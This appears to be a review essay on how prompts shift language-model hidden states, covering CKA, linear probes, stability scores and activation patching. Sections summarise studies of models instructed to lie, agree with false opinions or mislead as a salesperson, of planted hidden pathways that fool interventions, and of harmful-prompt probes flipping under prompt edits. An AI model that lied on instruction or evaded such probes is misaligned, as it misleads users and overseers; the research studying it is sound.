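In this experiment, CKA agreed almost perfectly with Procrustes distance and hardly at all with cosine similarity. The agreement with Procrustes doesn't rule out that CKA missed some drift, because neither measure detects a uniform shift. Usama and Chang treat cosine as a negative control, but cosine can respond to a uniform shift, so its disagreement with CKA may instead mean that CKA is missing a large part of the drift.

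Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave three language models the same texts with different questions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They asked what kind of transformation turns the last-token hidden states for one question into those for the other. They also tested three models that read images.

The simplest transformation adds one vector to every state. How well it can work depends on how similar the displacements are. If Δ̄ is the average displacement over the texts, then

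average ‖Δ‖² = ‖Δ̄‖² + average ‖Δ − Δ̄‖²

The first term on the right is the part of the drift that all the texts share, and the second is the part that differs between them. If two texts have displacements of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0). The average has a squared length of 9 and each displacement has a squared length of 10, so one added vector accounts for 90% of the squared drift.

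Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted five increasingly flexible transformations, then tested them on texts they had not used for fitting. The first is this shift. The second allows a rotation and one overall change of scale, and the third scales each rotated axis separately. The fourth is an affine map, which can mix the coordinates in any linear way, and the fifth is a small neural network. The shift explained the largest share of the drift, especially in the early layers. The affine map added the next largest share, mostly in the middle and late layers, and the neural network added little more.

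They then replaced the last-token state at one layer with its transformed version and let the model continue. The shift alone led the models to answer the new question more often, but it couldn't change the distances between texts, so it couldn't group them by emotion. The affine map was the first transformation to nearly recover that grouping, and it also brought the answers closer to those for the new question. No transformation can add information about an individual text, so the state for the topic question must already have contained much of what the model needed to identify the emotion.

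These shifts are shared across the final tokens of many texts. The result shows that the kind of component CKA removes can be the largest part of the drift and can change what the model writes. But Usama and Chang compared the tokens within one question, so the result doesn't prove that safety prompts shift those tokens uniformly.

As in *StateSwap*, some of the drift here reflects different outputs. The smallest displacements came from pairs such as "Does this text express joy?" and "Does this text express sadness?", which both call for a yes or no. The largest came from replacing an irrelevant question, such as "What is the capital of France?", with one about the text.

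### Restrictive and permissive prompts

Three of the four prompts in the safety category are restrictive, and the fourth is the opposite: "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." Usama and Chang compared the fourth prompt's CKA profile, the list of CKA values from layer to layer, with the profile for the three restrictive prompts. The correlation averaged 0.997, and they conclude that both kinds of instruction use identical computational pathways.

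That doesn't follow, because a CKA value reflects how much the arrangement of states changed but not the direction of the change. Suppose a question has three tokens with the hidden states in this table.

| Token | No system prompt | Restrictive prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0, −2) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

The two prompts move every state in exactly opposite directions, yet CKA with the original states is 0.32 for both. Usama and Chang prove that small changes lower CKA roughly in proportion to the square of their size, so small, equal changes in opposite directions lower it by about the same amount.

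A correlation between profiles also ignores their level and scale. If one prompt has CKA values of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 at three layers and another has 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, the correlation is 1, although the second prompt changes the states much more. The cosine between the average displacements for restrictive and permissive prompts would test the claim of a shared mechanism more directly. A value near 1 would support the claim, and a value near −1 would mean the prompts push the states in opposite directions.

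### Patching and behaviour

Usama and Chang used activation patching to test whether the layers with low CKA matter for the reply. They ran each model with a system prompt on ten coding tasks and replaced the activations at the five most affected layers with those from a run without the prompt. They then did the same at the five least affected layers. In 16 of 17 models, patching the most affected layers changed the share of code in the output by at least one percentage point more than patching the least affected layers did. In the three largest models, the share changed by more than 42 percentage points in the first case and less than 3 in the second.

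Some difference is likely by construction, because the replacement changes the states more at layers where they differ more. In several model families, the sharpest fall in CKA also came in the last 6% of the layers, where little computation remains that could undo the change. Control layers at similar depths, with displacements of similar size, would make the comparison fairer. The test measured code formatting, so it provides no evidence about whether safety prompts affect refusals.

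Models with more affected layers also gave more varied replies. Usama and Chang measured variety as one minus the average ROUGE-L, a score for shared word sequences, between replies under different system prompts. Across the 17 models, six of them from the Qwen2.5 family, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the share of affected layers. The correlation compares different models, so it can't show whether a system prompt that causes more drift in a given model also changes its replies more.

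### A direction that reverses

A framing can also change how the states for different inputs relate to each other. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, gave models true and false statements under system prompts that told them either to be honest or to lie. For each kind of prompt, they subtracted the average state for false statements from the average for true ones at each layer, which gave them a direction that separates true from false.

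In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers. They began to diverge around layer 9, became perpendicular, and ended up almost opposite. The pattern held for many of the 156 ways of telling the model to lie. It also appeared when the system prompt told the model to agree with a user's false opinion, and when the model played a role with an incentive to mislead, such as a salesperson on commission.

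The reversal requires true and false statements to move differently. If *v* is the direction under the honest prompt, and Δ_true and Δ_false are the average displacements that the lying prompt causes, then

*v*_lying = *v*_honest + Δ_true − Δ_false

Shifting every hidden state by the same amount doesn't change the direction from the average false statement to the average true one. Suppose, though, that the average true statement is at (1, 0) and the average false one at (−1, 0), and the lying prompt moves them to (−1, 3) and (1, 3). The direction reverses, from (2, 0) to (−2, 0). CKA between the two pairs of points is still 1, because it is unaffected by both the shared shift of (0, 3) and the reflection that swaps the points. An instruction can therefore reverse how a statement's truth relates to the model's hidden state without lowering CKA.

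Yang and colleagues interpret the change as the model first retrieving the truth and then rotating its representation to follow the instruction. There is a simpler possibility. Each direction may combine a part *t* for whether the statement is true with a part *o* for the answer the model is about to give. An honest model's answer matches the truth and a lying model's answer contradicts it, so the directions are *t* + *o* and *t* − *o*. If *t* and *o* are at right angles, the cosine between the directions is

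(‖*t*‖² − ‖*o*‖²) / (‖*t*‖² + ‖*o*‖²)

In early layers, before the model has prepared an answer, *o* is close to zero and the cosine is close to 1. The cosine is 0 when *o* and *t* are equally long, and −0.8 when *o* is three times as long as *t*. The cosine can therefore fall this far without any rotation of the representation of truth. Yang and colleagues left out the trials in which the model failed to lie when told to, so the answers in the lying condition always contradicted the truth, which fits this account.

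Their spatial test has the same ambiguity. When the models had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view, the left–right direction reversed in the later layers, but so did the correct answers. Having an honest model write "False" for true statements and "True" for false ones, as a harmless code, could separate the two explanations. If the directions still reversed, the reversal would reflect the answer and not deception.

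Yang and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that produce the effect. They ran the model with the honest prompt and replaced the outputs of a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, with those heads' average outputs under lying prompts. This shifted the answers towards lies and rotated the true–false direction, while replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They take this as evidence that the lying and the rotation have a common cause, but not that the rotation causes the lying.

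## Does a larger drift mean a changed answer?

Whether a drift changes the answer depends on how much of the displacement lies along directions that affect the answer, and on how far the original answer scored above the alternatives. A small drift can therefore change the answer when a larger one does not.

### Size, direction and lead

Suppose a model answers "yes" when the score *s* = *w*·*h* is positive and "no" when it is negative. This is a linear readout, since *w* is a fixed list of weights on the coordinates of the hidden state *h*. A displacement Δ changes the score by

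*w*·(*h* + Δ) − *w*·*h* = *w*·Δ = ‖*w*‖ ‖Δ‖ cos *θ*

where *θ* is the angle between *w* and Δ. Let *w* be (1, 0, 0) and *h* be (1, 0, 10), so the score is 1 and the answer is "yes".

| Displacement | Euclidean drift | Cosine drift | New score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10, 0) | 10 | 0.29 | 1 | Yes |
| (−2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.02 | −1 | No |
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.02 | 3 | Yes |

The first displacement is five times as long as the others but at right angles to *w*, so it doesn't change the answer. The second reverses it. The third is as long as the second but makes the original answer more secure.

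A displacement shorter than *s*/‖*w*‖ (here 1) can't reverse the answer, because the score can't fall by more than ‖*w*‖‖Δ‖. A longer displacement can reverse it, but isn't necessarily likely to. In a space with 4,096 coordinates, a random displacement typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so a displacement of length 1 along *w* changes the score about as much as a typical random one of length 64.

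A real model chooses among many tokens, and each competing token has its own *w*. If *γ*(*y*) is the unembedding vector of the leading token *y*, its lead over token *j* is (*γ*(*y*) − *γ*(*j*))·*h*, where *h* is the final hidden state. The model favors *y* as long as this lead is positive for every other token. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, point out that these conditions define a region of states that produce the same token. A state can therefore move far within the region without changing the token, but even a small move can change it if the state crosses the border.

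A middle layer has no fixed *w*, because later layers still process its state. A very small displacement Δ changes the final score by about *g*·Δ, where *g* is the gradient of the score with respect to that state. The gradient differs from prompt to prompt, and the approximation can fail for larger displacements. For example, suppose the later layers compute *x*₁ − max(0, *x*₂ − 5) from the state (*x*₁, *x*₂) = (1, 2). Raising *x*₂ by 2 has no effect, but raising it by 5 lowers the score from 1 to −1 and reverses the answer.

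Later layers can cancel a shift in a hidden state, and attention can bring in changes from other token positions. The drift of one middle-layer state therefore reflects only part of the change that reaches the output.

### Predicting a classifier's errors

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the size of a change and its effect on a readout. They first compared six kinds of prompt change, using 1,000 prompts and 27 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on eight language models. One example prompt was "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert". They added an irrelevant sentence or a distracting note, wrapped the text in an instruction or a label, inserted a comma, or changed "Maya" to "Olivia". They read the hidden state at the end of a phrase that appeared in every version.

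For each prompt and kind of change, they made five versions. From the SAE features that moved in the same direction in at least four of the five, they kept up to 20 with the largest movements. In all 27 SAEs, these recurring movements were larger on average for added context and wrappers than for punctuation and word swaps. With each SAE's average set to 1, the movement was 1.47 for irrelevant context and 0.31 for word swaps.

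The comparison doesn't control for how much text was changed. Within one kind of change, changing more text generally produced larger movements, so part of the gap may come from length. In Pythia, blocking attention to the added context cut the response to under 10% of its original value. This confirms that the response came from the context, but not that the context's meaning caused it.

Mei and Ma then trained linear probes on SAE features to classify prompts as harmful or benign, one for Gemma 3 4B and one for Llama 3.1 8B. If *a*_f is the scaled activation of feature *f* and *w*_f is its weight, the probe's score is

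*z* = Σ *w*_f *a*_f + *b*

The probe calls a prompt harmful if *z* exceeds a threshold *t*. The margin is *m* = *y*(*z* − *t*), where *y* is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for benign ones, so a positive margin means a correct verdict. If a change in the prompt moves each feature by *δ*_f, the new margin is exactly

*m*′ = *m* + *y* Σ *w*_f *δ*_f

Suppose a harmful prompt has a margin of 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 rises by 20, which adds 0.2 to the margin. Another feature, with a weight of 0.5, falls by 3, which subtracts 1.5. The new margin is −0.3, so the verdict is now wrong, even though the feature that moved most raised the margin.

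To predict failures, Mei and Ma estimated each feature's contribution from five versions of a prompt and tested the prediction on ten others. They counted a failure if the probe got the original right but at least two of the ten versions wrong. The table gives the AUROC for predicting failures, where 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original margin | 0.863 | 0.901 |
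| Original margin, adjusted for about 20 recurring features | 0.935 | 0.958 |
| Original margin, adjusted for all features | 0.965 | 0.964 |

In Gemma, three measures of drift size alone, including cosine, scored between 0.49 and 0.53. Reviewing the 20% of cases with the largest recurring feature changes would find 18.8% of the errors, about the same as reviewing a random 20%. Reviewing the 20% with the smallest original margins would find 68.9%, and selecting by the fully adjusted margin instead would find 94.1%.

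The adjusted margin has an advantage because the new margin is by definition the old margin plus the contributions. The result mainly shows that contributions estimated on some versions of a prompt carry over to others. The calculation also uses the true label to set *y*, so it can't be used to detect errors on new prompts whose labels are unknown.

Comparing the kinds of change in Llama also separates size from effect.

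| Change | Relative size of feature changes | Average margin lost | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting note | 1.39 | 0.49 | 9.5% |
| Irrelevant context | 1.18 | −0.03 | 7.5% |
| Instruction wrapper | 1.16 | 0.00 | 7.8% |
| Format wrapper | 1.01 | 0.03 | 6.9% |
| Word swap | 0.70 | 0.12 | 5.5% |
| Punctuation | 0.57 | 0.46 | 7.1% |

Extra punctuation reduced the margin nearly as much as distracting notes did, though it changed the features only about 40% as much. Irrelevant context did not reduce the margin on average, because gains on some prompts offset losses on others, but it still changed 7.5% of verdicts. In Gemma, context and wrappers reduced the margin more than local edits did on benign prompts and less on harmful ones. They pushed verdicts towards "harmful", which caused errors on benign prompts and prevented them on harmful ones.

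These results all concern a probe's outputs. The language models wrote no answers in these tests, and a model might not use the features that the probe uses.

### Does stability predict later answers?

Shi and colleagues tested answers directly by asking 16 models about 4,411 facts and maths problems, each in its original wording and in versions with a new phrasing, format, context or language. They measured the models' hidden states at the last prompt token, just before the answer.

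Their stability score corrects for two things that a raw distance ignores. A change such as translation may move the states for all facts in a similar way, so the team fitted a shift, a rotation and a change of scale on other items and removed that shared movement. They then divided what was left by the median distance between different items of the same type, such as two facts about people's native languages. Taking the median over the kinds of change and averaging over the last quarter of the layers gives the drift *D*, and

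stability = 1 / (1 + *D*)

A state that doesn't move beyond the shared change has a stability of 1. If it moves as far as the typical distance between two different facts, *D* is 1 and stability is 0.5.

The team kept only the items that a model answered correctly in their original wording. They computed stability from three of the four kinds of change and measured accuracy on the remaining one, repeating this until each kind had been left out once. Qwen2.5-7B answered 83.8% of the high-stability items correctly and 66.3% of the low-stability ones.

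That gap is substantial, but the model's output already contained much of the same information. For Qwen2.5-7B, a failure predictor based on output features had an AUROC of 0.7150, and adding stability raised it to 0.7169. For Qwen2.5-3B, adding stability raised it from 0.5993 to 0.6102. Difficult facts may have both unstable hidden states and hesitant answers, in which case the hidden states add little to what the output shows.

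A second score, which measures whether the facts in a group keep the same order of distances, raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B more, to 0.7262. But every fact in a group gets the same score, so the score may partly reflect which types of question are hard.

Stability is even less informative when comparing models, because a model's hidden state can be stable and still lead to a wrong answer. Gemma-3-1B had a stability of 0.68 and got 2.2% of the maths problems right, while Qwen2.5-14B had a stability of 0.65 and got 74.4% right.

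Correcting for shared movement removed 93% to 96% of the squared drift. The remainder helped predict which answers changed, raising AUROC by 1.2 percentage points over a predictor given the model, the type of fact and the kind of change. The shared movement could still lower accuracy across all facts, but a large total drift is a poor predictor of which fact the model will get wrong.

### Distances that include the answer

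In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead other models to answer it wrongly. On SimpleQuestions, a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-3B got 40% of the questions it had first answered correctly wrong after a single paraphrase, and GPT-5 got 10% wrong. Language models judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, so some of these failures may come from changes in meaning that they missed.

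The team then measured two distances in Qwen2.5-3B, both between final-token states at layer 18 of 36. *d*_Q is the distance between the original question and its paraphrase, and *d*_QA is the distance between the two questions with the model's answers attached. *d*_QA was larger for paraphrases that led to wrong answers than for those that kept the answer right. It was also usually larger than *d*_Q when the answer was wrong, and about the same or smaller when the answer stayed right.

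Yu and colleagues interpret this as drift at the level of the response, but the second distance includes the answer itself. If the model answers "Greek" to both versions, the two texts end in the same word, which brings their final states closer together than if it had answered "Greek" to one and "English" to the other. The distance would therefore be larger after a wrong answer even if the paraphrase had hardly affected the model beforehand.

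Attaching "Greek" to both questions, whatever the model answered, would remove this problem. If failing paraphrases still had a larger *d*_QA, the wording would have to be the cause.

They also applied the model's output step to each layer's hidden state and compared the probabilities of the correct and incorrect first tokens. In three examples, the original and the paraphrase differed little in the early and middle layers and more in the later ones. Because the team chose cases in which the answer changed, the preference had to reverse by the final layer, so only the depth of the reversal is informative. They describe these plots as diagnostic evidence, not proof of a cause.

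### The same decoded value, different answers

Two prompts can also produce similar hidden states and still get different answers. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked Llama-3.2-3B how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples, using five phrasings. The table shows which number scores highest when the output step is applied to the last token's hidden state before and after layer 26, close to the end of the model.

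| Phrasing | Entering layer 26 | Leaving layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("Count the number of times…") | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The number decoded at layer 26 is 10, the correct count, for both of the first two phrasings, but the model answers 10 only for the second. Comparing the decoded numbers alone would not reveal this difference. With the "tally" phrasing, the number decoded at layer 26 is wrong, but the model's answer is correct.

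Different hidden states can decode to the same number. Taking the top number discards its lead over the others, and that lead may explain the different answers. The feedforward part of layer 26 raised 14 relative to 10 by 1.75 logits in the original phrasing and by 1.06 in the "how many" phrasing. If 10 had led by 1.5 logits beforehand in both, 14 would have overtaken it only in the original phrasing.

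Venkatesh tested whether this part of the layer affects the answer by setting its output to zero for the original phrasing. This raised the correct answer's logit relative to that of 14 by 2.25, but the model still answered 14. Replacing the output with its average over lists of different words changed the answer to 11. The model also wrongly answers 11 for a list of ten different words, so the 11 may have come from the replacement.

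Venkatesh argues that the model represents the count correctly but fails to express it, partly because linear probes could recover the count from nearly every layer. The probes were trained on only 13 prompts, which repeated a word 3 to 15 times. More repetitions also make the prompt longer, so the probes may have recovered the prompt's length instead of the count. The comparison between phrasings doesn't depend on the probes, but it uses only one prompt per phrasing.

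### Activation patching

The evidence so far is mostly correlational. Activation patching tests whether a displacement causes a change in the answer, in three runs:

1. Run the original prompt and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and position.
2. Run the changed prompt and record its answer.
3. Run the changed prompt again, overwrite the state at the matching position with the saved one, and let the model continue.

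Researchers can compute recovery from the correct answer's lead over the wrong one instead of from accuracy. If the lead is 3 for the original prompt, −1 for the changed one and 2 after patching, the patch regains 3 of the 4 points lost, so recovery is 3/4. The answer is right again, although the patch hasn't restored the full lead.

The patch can also go the other way, from the changed prompt into the original, and the two directions can give different results. Suppose a distractor disturbs two positions, and either disturbance alone would spoil the answer. Inserting one of them into the original run spoils the answer, but removing one from the changed run doesn't repair it, because the other remains. A failed repair therefore doesn't prove that the displacement was harmless.

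Overwriting a state can change the answer for reasons that have nothing to do with its content, so the experiment needs controls.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A displacement of the same length in a random direction | Any disturbance of this size would do |
| The displacement from a harmless paraphrase, scaled to the same length | Any ordinary change in wording would do |
| The state from a different question of the same type | The patch supplies the question type or format, not the answer |
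| A displacement of the same length at a layer the change hardly affected | The patch would work at any layer |

The random direction is the weakest of these controls. It has only a small component along any given direction, so it will usually have less effect than a real displacement, whatever that displacement represents. The harmless paraphrase is a better control. The displacement lengths also have to match at the unaffected layer, which they didn't in the system-prompt study.

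Shi and colleagues used the third control. They replaced the last-token state for a changed question with the state for the original wording of either the same question or a different question of the same type. They then recorded how often the model gave the target answer.

| Depth of the patched layer | Same question | Different question |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 38% | 36% |
| 50% to 75% | 64% | 34% |
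| Final quarter | 87% | 7% |

At 40% to 50% depth, patching in the state from the wrong question worked almost as well as patching in the state from the right one. Without this control, a researcher might have concluded that the patch restored a particular fact. In the final quarter of the layers, the state clearly carries information about the specific answer. But a patch this late, like the one in *The Intrusion Pathway*, doesn't show where the change in wording caused the error.

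### When the patched state is unnatural

Patching relies on the model processing the altered state as it would a normal one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often produce states outside the range that ordinary inputs produce, and noted that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15. Such a state may trigger computations that no real prompt would. In the earlier example with max(0, *x*₂ − 5), an intervention that raises *x*₂ above 6 reverses the answer even if no prompt raises it that high.

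Even a state copied from a real prompt can create an unnatural combination, because the states at the other positions come from a different prompt. Later layers may also compensate for the patch, which makes the displacement look less important than it is.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers can detect this problem. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

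In a task where the model had to continue a sentence with "he" or "she", a patched state's distance to the nearest natural state was a poor way to detect successes that relied on a hidden pathway. Its AUROC was 0.21 to 0.46, meaning that these successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that the pathways let small, ordinary-looking changes alter the decision, while genuine successes often needed larger changes. Drift fails to predict answers for much the same reason.

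Liu and Chen got better results from later layers. They limited each neuron there to the range it has on natural prompts with the same output, then measured how much of the decision's lead disappeared. This identified the false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

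The risk also depends on the intervention. Some methods train a direction so that moving the state along it produces the desired output. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were visible in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of one such method's successes came mainly through those pathways. In unmodified models, no successful patch that copied a whole state from another prompt relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring for ordinary patching, but checking for out-of-range neurons can miss false successes. In the modified models, the check caught 80% to 94% of them when individual neurons left their normal range, and at most 2.6% when only the combination of neurons was unusual.
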